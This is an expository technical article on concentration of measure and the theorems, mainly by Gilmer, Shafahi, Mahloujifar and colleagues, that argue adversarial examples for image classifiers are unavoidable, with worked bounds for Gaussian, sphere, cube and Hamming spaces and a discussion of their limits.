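# Concentration of measure and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

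## The claim and the geometry behind it

In many high-dimensional spaces, every set that holds more than a very small share of the probability lies close to almost every point. This property is called concentration of measure. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it. Since 2018, several research groups have used concentration of measure to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier that makes some mistakes or, in some versions of the argument, for any classifier at all. The dispute is mainly about whether real images satisfy the theorems' assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, repeats the argument but concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

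A good image classifier is right about almost every image in its test set, yet for almost every one of those images an attacker can find another that looks the same to a person and that the classifier gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes this using the probability that a random input is misclassified and the average distance from a random input to the nearest misclassified one, both of which are tiny. In ordinary three-dimensional space, this combination is rare. A lump containing 1% of the air in a room is far from most of the room, and that air would have to be scattered like dust to come within a centimetre of every point. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that a classifier's errors need not be scattered, because in a high-dimensional space even a single compact lump of them can be close to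 nearly every point. Researchers had previously looked for a defect that scatters a network's errors, proposing that networks are too linear, that adversarial examples lie off the surface on which real data sit, or that large singular values in the weight matrices amplify small changes.

In its general form the argument has three steps.

1. The classifier is imperfect. The inputs that it labels wrongly form a set, the error region, with some non-zero probability, say 1%.
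2. The inputs come from a concentrated distribution. The error region together with all points within some small distance ε of it therefore holds nearly all the probability.
3. A randomly drawn input almost certainly lies within ε of an error, and an attacker with a budget of ε can move it there.

Step 1 holds for every image classifier in use, and step 3 only restates step 2 from the attacker's side, so the argument depends on step 2. That step involves the data and the way of measuring distance, but not network architecture or training, so the conclusion, where it holds, applies to every classifier with that error rate, including future ones. On such data, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer mistakes.

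The argument has two limits even where its premises hold. It shows that a nearby error exists but gives no method for finding it. And if a classifier errs only on a set of inputs that has probability zero under the data distribution, concentration of measure does not limit how far those errors can be from other inputs.

The geometry was known before 2018. Paul Lévy had observed concentration of measure on high-dimensional spheres by 1951, Vitali Milman turned it into a general tool in the early 1970s, and Michel Talagrand extended it in the 1990s to spaces built from many independent coordinates. Gilmer and colleagues applied it to classifiers on spheres, and others soon did the same for cubes and for image generators. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a version for any concentrated distribution.

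### Distance, risk and expansion

An image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 dimensions. Researchers measure the size of a change to such a point in several ways. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed. (For strings of bits, ℓ0 distance is the same as Hamming distance.)

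The same change can have very different sizes under these measures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the range, is a change of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 3,072 in ℓ0. Turning a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in all three. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value is meaningful only if the norm is specified.

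Let μ be the probability distribution of inputs, f the classifier and c the function that gives each input its true label. The error region E is the set of inputs where f and c differ. The classifier's risk is μ(E), the probability that a random input falls in E. The ε-expansion of E, written E(ε), is E together with every point within distance ε of it. The adversarial risk is μ(E(ε)), the probability that a random input is in E or within distance ε of it. When ε = 0, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk.

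Researchers seldom measure adversarial risk directly, because finding the nearest error is computationally hard. They instead report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. An attack can miss errors, so robust accuracy tends to overstate how robust the classifier is.

The concentration function describes how slowly sets can grow in a given space. For each ε, consider every set A that holds at least half the probability, find the one whose ε-expansion is smallest, and record what remains outside:

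α(ε) = 1 − inf { μ(A(ε)) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

A distribution is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows. The choice of one half is a mathematical convention, and an awkward one here, since no serious classifier is wrong half the time. There are two ways round it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody expand the error region twice: once to bring it from its initial 1% up to half the space, and again to take it from half to nearly everything. The alternative is to replace one half by an arbitrary level of risk r and ask for the smallest possible expansion of a set with at least that probability:

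h(r, ε) = inf { μ(A(ε)) : μ(A) ≥ r }

This second quantity leads to the notion of intrinsic robustness, which Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, introduced. It is the highest robustness that any classifier with risk at least r could have on a given distribution, and it satisfies

intrinsic robustness = 1 − h(r, ε)

The equation holds because any set A can be an error region, since a classifier can agree with the true labels outside A and contradict them inside it. Searching over all classifiers with risk at least r is therefore the same as searching over all sets with probability at least r, and the most robust of these classifiers is the one whose error region grows most slowly. Without the condition "at least r", the most robust classifier would be the perfect one, with a robustness of 1.

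Intrinsic robustness depends only on the data distribution, the norm, the perturbation budget and the level of risk. If it is low, no classifier with that level of risk can be robust. A high value shows that a suitable error region exists, but a training algorithm that produces a classifier with that region may be hard to find or may not exist.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Under the definition of adversarial risk above, an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the changed input. Much of the literature uses a slightly different definition, and the choice determines whether a perfect classifier can be vulnerable. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions by what each one compares with f(x′), the classifier's label for the changed input x′.

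| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example of x if | A perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the label is wrong for the changed input | has no adversarial examples |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the label differs from the one before the change | can have them |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the label differs from the original input's true label | can have them |

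A simple example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the true label is 1 exactly when the first three bits are all 1, and the classifier computes exactly this rule. Flipping one of those three bits in an input labelled 1 changes the prediction to 0, which no longer matches the original label. The changed input is therefore an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because 0 is now the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of this kind, both in theory and with two standard learning algorithms, and found that the definitions could give markedly different bounds. They recommended the error-region definition as the default because every adversarial example under it is an actual mistake.

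The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original input correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance coincide. If small perturbations never change the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both assumptions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and changes too slight for a person to notice. Experimenters can therefore usually ignore the distinction.

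Under the error-region definition, the argument works only for an imperfect classifier, because a perfect one has an empty error region and an empty set does not expand. Under the prediction-change definition, the argument can start from the set of inputs that receive a particular label. If the classifier labels a tenth of all inputs "cat", then in a concentrated space nearly every input is close to one labelled "cat", whether or not the classifier makes mistakes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes results of this type for the sphere, the ball and the cube, which show that however you divide the space into a few pieces of non-negligible size, most points will have a neighbour in a different piece.

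This stronger conclusion conflicts with the second assumption, that small perturbations leave the true label unchanged. The true classes also divide the space into a few large pieces, so in a concentrated space most inputs lie close to a point whose *true* label is different. The assumption therefore fails at about the same budget at which the theorem takes effect, and some of the points the theorem counts as adversarial examples may be correctly labelled members of another class.

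The choice of definition also resolves an apparent contradiction. Concentration arguments link robustness to accuracy, since fewer errors leave more distance to the nearest one. Yet Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that robustness and accuracy conflict on certain problems. Their result uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which even the correct rule can count as fragile, while the concentration results of Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues use the error-region definition.

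### A worked case: the Gaussian

The neatest example of a concentrated distribution is the Gaussian in n dimensions, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson in 1974, and Christer Borell independently in 1975, showed that half-spaces expand most slowly in this space under ℓ2 distance. A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Such a result is called an isoperimetric inequality, after the ancient problem of which figure with a given area has the shortest perimeter (the circle).

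Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

μ(E(ε)) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/σ )

for every set E, with equality when E is a half-space. The right-hand side is easy to derive for a half-space. Only one direction matters, the one at right angles to the boundary, and along that direction the distribution is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. A half-space with probability 1% consists of the points more than 2.33 standard deviations out along that direction. Expanding it by ε moves the boundary inwards by ε. The hard part of the theorem, which the half-space calculation does not touch, is that no other shape does better.

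Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian inputs. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, at least 9% of all inputs lie within one standard deviation of an error, at least 37% within two, and at least half within 2.33. Another 2.33, for a total of about 4.65, raises the figure to at least 99%. The two steps of 2.33 correspond to the two stages of the general argument, which expands a small set to half the space and then to almost all of it. These figures are the best case for the defender, which occurs when the errors form a half-space.

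Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only roughly doubles the upper bound on the median distance to the nearest error, to 4.75 standard deviations.

The inequality does not contain the dimension n, but the typical length of a Gaussian point grows with n. The squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so the typical length is σ√n. In three dimensions that is 1.73σ, which is shorter than a distance of 2.33σ. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 55σ, and 2.33σ is roughly 4% of it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, the figure would be 0.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same comparison for random noise added to a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 5.54. If a linear classifier errs on 1%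 of the noisy copies, there is an error at distance 0.23 from the clean image, less than a twentieth of that length. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, nearly all of them useless for crossing the boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one direction that crosses it.

### What "small" means

So the theorems guarantee perturbations that are small relative to the typical length of an input. The stated distances to the nearest error look inconsistent: they are of order 1/√n on a sphere of radius 1, constant for Gaussian inputs with σ = 1, and of order √n flipped bits for strings of n bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) explain in a remark that the spaces have different scales. Distances between typical points are about 1 on the sphere and proportional to n for bit strings. Dividing by the typical size gives order 1/√n in all three cases. Malekzadeh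 Goradel and colleagues also adjust for scale, dividing the squared length of the perturbation by n to get the mean squared change per pixel value. By this measure, a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length becomes invisible as the resolution rises.

In practice, experimenters instead fix the budget in advance, usually at a level that a person would hardly notice, and often in ℓ∞. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses for its headline estimate. A perturbation that vanishes relative to input length as n goes to infinity may still exceed a fixed budget at n = 3,072, and whether it does depends heavily on the norm.

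For a rough calculation, take Gaussian inputs with σ = 0.5 as a crude stand-in for CIFAR-sized images. Their typical length is 27.7, the same as that of a uniformly mid-grey image with every value at 0.5. If a classifier errs on 1% of these inputs, at least half of them are within an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 of an error. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255, a practical attack budget, is a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An attacker who could move up to that distance in any direction could reach an error from at least 88% of inputs.

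An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not give the attacker that freedom. Prescott and colleagues extended the Gaussian inequality to ℓ∞ and showed that for a Gaussian with independent, equally spread coordinates, the slowest-growing set is a half-space defined by a threshold on one coordinate. For example, a classifier might err whenever one particular pixel value is extremely high. The attacker then has to raise that value a long way, but the budget allows only 8/255, so the adversarial risk is about 1.2%, compared with an ordinary risk of 1%. Real pixel values are also strongly correlated, which weakens the ℓ∞ inequality further.

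## Theorems for data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube

High-dimensional Gaussian data nearly all lie close to the surface of a sphere, so almost the same result holds for data spread evenly over a sphere. The cube is a better model of images, because every image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in [0,1]ⁿ. Theorems from 2018 cover both shapes. One starts from a classifier's errors, as the general argument does, and the others use only the labels it assigns.

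### How far a cap of errors reaches

Gilmer and colleagues invented a task with two concentric spheres in n dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of them, and the classifier has to tell which. A perfect rule exists (compare the point's length with any number between 1 and 1.3), so errors here are never the fault of the data. The theorem concerns the inner sphere. Let p be the classifier's accuracy there, with p at least one half, and let E be the set of inner points that it gets wrong. The average distance d(E) from a random inner point to the nearest point of E then satisfies

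d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n )

where O(...) means "up to a constant factor".

To prove this, one looks for the error region of a given probability that has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. Tadeusz Figiel, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman showed in 1977 that this region is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, like the region north of some latitude.

In high dimensions, a cap of probability 1% begins close to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n, the height of a random point above the equator follows a bell curve with standard deviation close to 1/√n, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. The 1% cap starts where the top 1% of this bell curve starts, at a height of 2.33/√n. On an ordinary globe, a 1% cap stays within 12 degrees of the pole. At n = 500,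 it begins at a height of 0.104, which is six degrees north of the equator.

Since a random point is close to the equator, its average distance to the cap is also about 0.10, on a sphere where two random points are typically 1.41 apart. No classifier with 1% error can achieve a larger average distance at n = 500. The limit rises to 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million at the same n, and falls to 0.042 for 1% error at n = 3,072. (The proof sketch in the paper contains an extra factor of √2, which the big-O notation absorbs. Gilmer and colleagues measured the distances from a million sampled points to actual caps and found that Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, without the extra factor, fits closely.) Networks trained on this task come close to the limit.

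The same inequality also applies to the correctly classified points. They make up 99% of the sphere, so expanding that set by a small distance covers nearly all the errors. At n = 500, the average distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified point is at most about 0.015. Nearly every error is therefore a slightly changed version of some correctly classified point, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on this data are not a special kind of input. A detector that looks for signs of tampering has nothing to find.

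### Starting from labels instead of errors

A perfect classifier for the two spheres has no adversarial examples within the data. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed this exception by putting all the classes on the same sphere and considering only how the classifier divides it.

Their sphere theorem uses two numbers for each class c. The fraction f is the share of the sphere that the classifier labels c. The number V is the peak of the class's probability density relative to an even spread, so that V = 1 for a class that covers the whole sphere evenly and V = 2 for one that covers half of it evenly. Suppose f is at most one half, which can fail for only one class. Then a random point x of class c is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

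1 − V · √(π/8) · exp( −(n−1)ε²/2 )

Distance here runs along the surface. The proof is short:

1. Let R be the region labelled c. Its complement covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to Lévy, the ε-expansion of that complement is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere.
3. By a bound of Milman and Gideon Schechtman from 1986, the ε-expansion of a half-sphere misses at most a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
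4. A point of class c is safe only if it lies in this missed part, deep inside R. The class's density is nowhere more than V times the even one, so the probability of a safe point is at most V times the missed fraction.

None of these steps depends on the classifier making mistakes. The theorem applies to a perfectly accurate classifier as much as to a bad one, because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

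When n = 500 and a class is spread evenly over half of the sphere, at least 90% of its points are misclassified or within ε = 0.1 of a point given another label. At ε = 0.2, more than 99.99% are.

The straight-line distance between two points on the sphere is never more than the distance along the surface, and the largest change to any one coordinate is never more than the straight-line distance. The bound therefore also holds in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ result is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical coordinate on this sphere has a size of only 0.045, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.1 could replace it entirely.

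### From the Gaussian to the cube

The sphere proof does not transfer to the cube, because no single family of shapes expands most slowly there. The slowest-expanding shape, if there is one, depends on the volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues used the Gaussian inequality instead.

The function Φ links the two spaces. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, then Φ(z) is its percentile, which is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector therefore gives an evenly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ is greatest at 0, where it equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the map shrinks every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5.

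Now take any set A in the cube, and let B be the set of Gaussian points that land in A. The two have equal probability in their own spaces. Every Gaussian point within √(2π)·ε of B lands within ε of A, so the ε-expansion of A is at least as probable as the √(2π)·ε-expansion of B. The Gaussian inequality bounds the latter from below, which gives

vol(A(ε)) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(vol A) + √(2π)·ε )

If A fills at least half of the cube, Φ⁻¹(vol A) is at least 0, and the part that the expansion misses has a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). A standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve is

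1 − Φ(t) < exp(−t²/2) / (t·√(2π))

With t = √(2π)·ε, the exponent becomes −πε² and the denominator becomes 2πε.

The rest of the proof repeats the one for the sphere. Write U for the peak density of class c on the cube, where an even spread has density 1. If the classifier labels at most half of the cube c, then a random point of that class is misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of ε of another label with probability at least

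1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 1 − 0.0069, or about 99.3%. The diagonal of the cube has length √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A change of length 1 is therefore less than 2% of the diagonal, and this percentage shrinks as n grows.

Shafahi and colleagues print this formula inconsistently, sometimes with −2πε² as the exponent and sometimes without the ε in the denominator. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues returned to the proof and restored the version above. The bound with the doubled exponent is false. One counterexample is the half of the cube where the pixel values add up to at most n/2. Random points have a standard deviation of 1/√12 along the cube's diagonal, so for large n a fraction of about 2.1 × 10⁻¹² of the cube lies more than a distance of 2 from that half. The doubled exponent would allow only 1.0 × 10⁻¹².

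### What a bounded density requires

No classifier could handle the case U = 1 well. A class with U = 1 covers the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns its label to at most half of the cube misclassifies at least half of the class, even without an attack. Most of the points it classifies correctly are close to the boundary.

A fairer example has ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, so that U = 10 and a perfect classifier exists. At ε = 1 the formula still guarantees that 93% of each class is vulnerable. The unsimplified inequality, which accounts for how small each region is, raises this to 99.9%. Since the classifier is perfect, the nearby points that it assigns to another class really do belong to that class.

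Real image classes fill less than a tenth of the cube, and U grows very quickly as a class shrinks. If each of a class's 3,072 pixel values is spread evenly and independently over a fraction s of its range, then U = (1/s)^3072.

| Share of its range that each pixel value uses | Peak density U | Smallest ε at which the ℓ2 bound is not vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.0 |
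| 90% | about 10¹⁴¹ | 10 |
| 50% | about 10⁹²⁵ | 26 |

Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. With that distance as the budget, the bound is informative only if U is below about 146,000, and a class exceeds this limit once each pixel value avoids 0.4% of its range. The bound is uninformative for compact classes because a classifier may assign such a class as much as half of the cube, most of which contains no data and acts as a safety margin.

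The theorem is thus strong for classes that look like static and silent about classes that are even slightly compact. Everything depends on how U grows with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the bound in terms of γ, the mean squared change per pixel value, where ε² = nγ:

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

If U stays bounded as n grows, the probability tends to 1 for every fixed γ > 0, but the bound becomes vacuous if U grows exponentially in n at a rate above πγ. The paper's measurements on photographs suggest this kind of rapid growth.

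### Why the ℓ∞ bound is weak

The bound for ℓ∞ on the cube has the same formula as for ℓ2, but it is far less useful. The cube's ℓ2 diagonal grows with the dimension while its ℓ∞ width is always 1, so a fixed ε never becomes relatively small in ℓ∞. For U = 1 and ε = 8/255, the formula gives a lower bound of −4 on the probability, which is uninformative. The unsimplified inequality gives 53%, but half of the points in this case are misclassified before the attack, so the attack adds only three percentage points.

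A cleverer proof would not help, because some classifiers nearly match the bound. One example is a classifier that splits the cube according to whether one particular pixel value exceeds one half. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can push an image across the boundary only if its deciding value is within 0.031 of one half. Such images fill 3.1% of the cube on each side of the boundary, almost exactly what the inequality guarantees. Shafahi and colleagues also note that sets exist whose ℓ∞ expansion nearly matches the bound. Prescott and colleagues met the same obstacle with the Gaussian.

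The guarantee is somewhat stronger for classes that occupy small regions. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so any classifier assigns at least one of them no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class filled such a region evenly, with U = 1,000, the unsimplified inequality would guarantee that 23% of its points are vulnerable at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This guarantee is nontrivial but falls far short of "almost every image", and it again depends on a class whose images look like noise.

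### Changing only a few pixel values

An attacker may also leave most of the image alone and change a few values by as much as the cube permits. The Gaussian argument says nothing useful about this case, so Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method of Talagrand's. For any set A in the cube, it shows that the part of the cube from which one cannot reach A by changing at most ε values has a volume of at most

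exp(−ε²/n) / vol(A)

The proof bounds the average over the cube of exp(t·d), where d is the number of values one must change to reach A and t is a positive constant. It uses induction on the number of dimensions. To reach A from a given point, one can either keep the last coordinate and search within that slice of the cube, or change that coordinate, which counts as one change, and then search among all slices. Taking the better option at each step gives the bound on the average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then bounds the share of points with large d, and choosing t = 2ε/n gives the result.

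For classification, A is everything the classifier does not label c, with a volume of at least one half. A random point of class c is therefore misclassified, or an attacker can give it another label by changing at most ε values, with probability at least

1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n)

With U = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 values, about 4% of the image, is enough for 99% of points. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the number is about 890, or 0.6%.

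For CIFAR-sized images, the formula is vacuous when fewer than 47 values are changed, even at U = 1. The theorem therefore does not explain how experimenters have fooled networks by changing a single pixel.

### A guarantee for at least one image

The three theorems above cover most points of a class. Shafahi and colleagues also asked when a class must contain at least one point with an adversarial example, which requires much less. Neither U nor the shape of the density matters any more, only the volume of the class's support, the region where its density is above zero. If the classifier assigns class c less than half of the cube, some point of c has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε whenever

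vol(support of c) ≥ ½ · exp(−πε²)

The argument expands the class instead of its complement. If the points within ε of the class's support fill more than half of the cube, they cannot all lie in the region labelled c, which fills at most half. Some point of the class is therefore within ε of a point with another label.

At ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on a standard network, the right-hand side is about 10⁻¹³⁷. The condition is still demanding, because a cube of that volume in 3,072 dimensions has sides of length 0.90, so a class would have to vary over about 90% of the range of every pixel value independently. They observe that at ε = √n the condition holds for any class that contains a cube with sides of about 0.043, but they warn that such an ε is not small. It equals the full diagonal of the unit cube, so an attacker with that budget can turn any image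 into any other.

A similar condition applies to an attacker who changes a limited number of values, but only when that limit is at least about √(n·ln 2 / 2), which is 33 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Ways out, and a reply

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways in which a classifier could escape their theorems.

The most important case is a very large U. In the extreme, the images of a class lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, like a sheet of paper in a room. Such a surface has no volume, so the density on it is infinite and the bounds give no information. "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" handles this case by thickening the surface with random noise of at most ε₁ in every pixel value. The noisy images fill a region with positive volume, so the theorems apply to them with a second budget ε₂. Attackers were already doing something similar, often taking a small random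 step before searching for an adversarial example.

The reply works in principle, but the resulting bounds are weak. For a class consisting of a single CIFAR-sized image, adding noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to every pixel value produces copies that fill a cube with sides of 0.063. The ℓ2 bound then becomes informative only at ε₂ = 52, while the diagonal of the full image cube is 55. A more varied class gives a stronger bound, but if its surface has far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, the noise is still the only variation in most directions.

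A classifier could also decline to answer. The theorems assume that it assigns a class to every point in the cube. With a "don't know" option, the labelled regions can be small areas around the data, and an attacker who moves an image out of one region may be unable to reach another. The attacker can still push images out of the labelled regions, though, and a classifier that answers "don't know" to slightly altered images is much less useful. For some purposes that is acceptable, since a refusal is easier to handle than a confident mistake.

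Another suggestion is to compress images before classifying them. This reduces the number of dimensions, which could help if it doesn't raise U much or reduce accuracy. It has also been suggested that adversarial examples may exist but take too long to find. Shafahi and colleagues showed, in a separate theorem on artificially enlarged images of handwritten digits, that resolution alone does not determine vulnerability to adversarial examples.

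### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

The theorems so far all concern an attacker who accepts any wrong label. An attacker who wants a stop sign to pass for a speed-limit sign has to reach the region of the cube with that label, which may be much smaller than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case in 2026.

Their theorem has two conditions. The source class i must have a bounded density, with peak U. And there must be a number V₀ > 0, independent of n, such that the classifier assigns every class a region with a volume of at least V₀. Then, with probability at least

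1 − U · exp(−πnγ)

a random point of class i already carries the chosen label j, or an attacker can move it to label j with a mean squared change that tends to γ as n grows.

The proof expands the target region in two stages. An expansion by

ε₀ = √( ln(1/V₀) / π )

brings it up to half of the cube. A further expansion by ε then covers all but a fraction exp(−πε²), as in the untargeted case. So the price of choosing the target is the extra distance ε₀. This is 0.86 if the smallest region fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if it fills a thousandth, whatever the dimension. For a fixed γ, the main distance ε = √(nγ) grows with n, and the extra distance becomes negligible beside it.

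How soon the extra distance becomes negligible depends on γ. The successful attacks in their experiments needed mean squared changes of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. At γ = 10⁻⁵ and a resolution of 400 by 400 pixels, ε is 2.2, and adding 0.86 nearly doubles the squared change. At CIFAR size and the same γ, ε is only 0.18, so the extra distance is nearly five times as large as ε.

An accurate classifier need not satisfy the condition on volumes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that m regions have an average volume of 1/m and that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial share of the cube. But nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static. A classifier could label all static "cat" and leave every other class a vanishingly small region around its real photographs without losing any accuracy. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical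 question that measuring accuracy on photographs does not answer.

In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks with a chosen target needed modestly larger changes than attacks without one. They compared the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate on the most robust of 16 models at each resolution. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the targeted attack needed 3.8 times as much at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.3 times as much at 400 by 400. For photographs of food, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. For a third collection, in which the task is to tell which AI image generator made a picture, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 by 128 pixels and then rose to 3.9 at the highest resolution. They attribute the rise to numerical noise, because the changes at that resolution are extremely small. The downward trend on the two photographic collections agrees with the theorem but only weakly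 supports the geometric explanation, since they estimate that these image classes are far too compact for the bound to be informative.

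## Theorems for any concentrated distribution

The proofs for the sphere and the cube each depend on an inequality specific to that shape. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues requires only an upper bound on the concentration function α(ε), which is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set covering at least half of it. Mathematicians can often find such a bound without knowing which sets expand most slowly, so the theorem covers many more spaces, though with looser constants.

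### Expanding the error region twice

Let r be the classifier's risk and E its error region. Because r is normally far below one half, the proof expands E twice.

1. Choose ε₁ so that α(ε₁) is less than r. The ε₁-expansion of E then holds more than half of the probability. Suppose that it did not. The set S of points outside it would hold at least half, so the ε₁-expansion of S would miss less than r. Since E has probability r, it could not fit into the missed part, and some error would lie within ε₁ of a point in S. But S contains only points that are further than ε₁ from every error.
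2. Choose ε₂ so that α(ε₂) is at most δ, the share of inputs that the attacker is willing to miss. The expanded set already holds more than half of the probability, so expanding it by a further ε₂ leaves at most δ outside.

An attacker with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂ can thus reach an error from all but a share δ of inputs.

How large this budget is depends on how fast α falls. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, that satisfies

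α(ε) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂nε²)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ for every n. Solving for the two budgets gives

ε₁ = √( ln(k₁/r) / (k₂n) ) and ε₂ = √( ln(k₁/δ) / (k₂n) )

where ε₁ strictly has to be a little larger than this. Both are of order 1/√n when typical distances are about 1. Multiplying by n, for spaces such as bit strings where typical distances are about n, gives the O(√n) budget.

The printed theorem takes the square root of the sum of two logarithms, but its proof gives the sum of their square roots, which is larger, so the printed budget is too small. For Gaussian data and a risk of 1%, by the printed formula an attacker could reach 99% of inputs with a budget of 3.96 standard deviations. If the errors form a half-space, that budget reaches only 95%. The corrected formula gives 5.59 standard deviations, and the exact budget needed is 4.65.

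A similar argument bounds the average distance to the nearest error. This average equals the integral, over all z, of the probability that an input is further than z from an error. That probability is at most 1 − r up to z = ε₁, and from there on it is at most α(z − ε₁). Hence

average distance ≤ (1 − r)·ε₁ + ∫₀^∞ α(z) dz

which is again of order 1/√n in a normal Lévy family. In the Gaussian example it comes to 3.4 standard deviations, and the true average for a half-space of errors is 2.33.

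Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the budget depends on the risk only through its logarithm, so it still vanishes relative to typical distances for any risk that shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n.

Besides the sphere, the Gaussian and the cube, the known normal Lévy families include the solid ball and the group of rotations in n dimensions. In 2025, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* used concentration on the rotation group to study networks with random weights, rather than the distribution of the data. Random permutations also form a Lévy family if the distance between two permutations is the number of positions where they differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not, but they leave open whether images are concentrated. Their impression comes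 from spaces that mathematicians have studied.

### Lists of independent entries

A simple example is a list of n independent entries, which need not be numbers and may each have a different distribution. The distance between two lists is the Hamming distance, the number of entries where they differ. Talagrand's bound for the cube, exp(−ε²/n) / vol(A), also holds for these lists, with the probability μ(A) in place of the volume.

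Suppose that each record in a database has 10,000 independent entries and that a classifier mislabels 1% of records. To reach an error from 99% of records, an attacker needs a budget with

exp(−ε²/10,000) / 0.01 ≤ 0.01, or ε ≥ 100·√(ln 10,000) ≈ 303.5

So 304 changes, about 3% of the record, are enough for any classifier. The two-stage argument would give about 460. Talagrand's inequality gives a smaller number because it applies directly to sets that hold less than half of the probability. On average, a record is at most 152 changes from an error. With a million entries, 3,035 changes would be enough, or 0.3% of the record.

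The entries must be independent. If a single coin flip sets all 10,000 entries at once, half the records are all zeros and half are all ones. A classifier could be wrong on every record of zeros, and an attacker would still have to change all 10,000 entries of a record of ones to reach an error.

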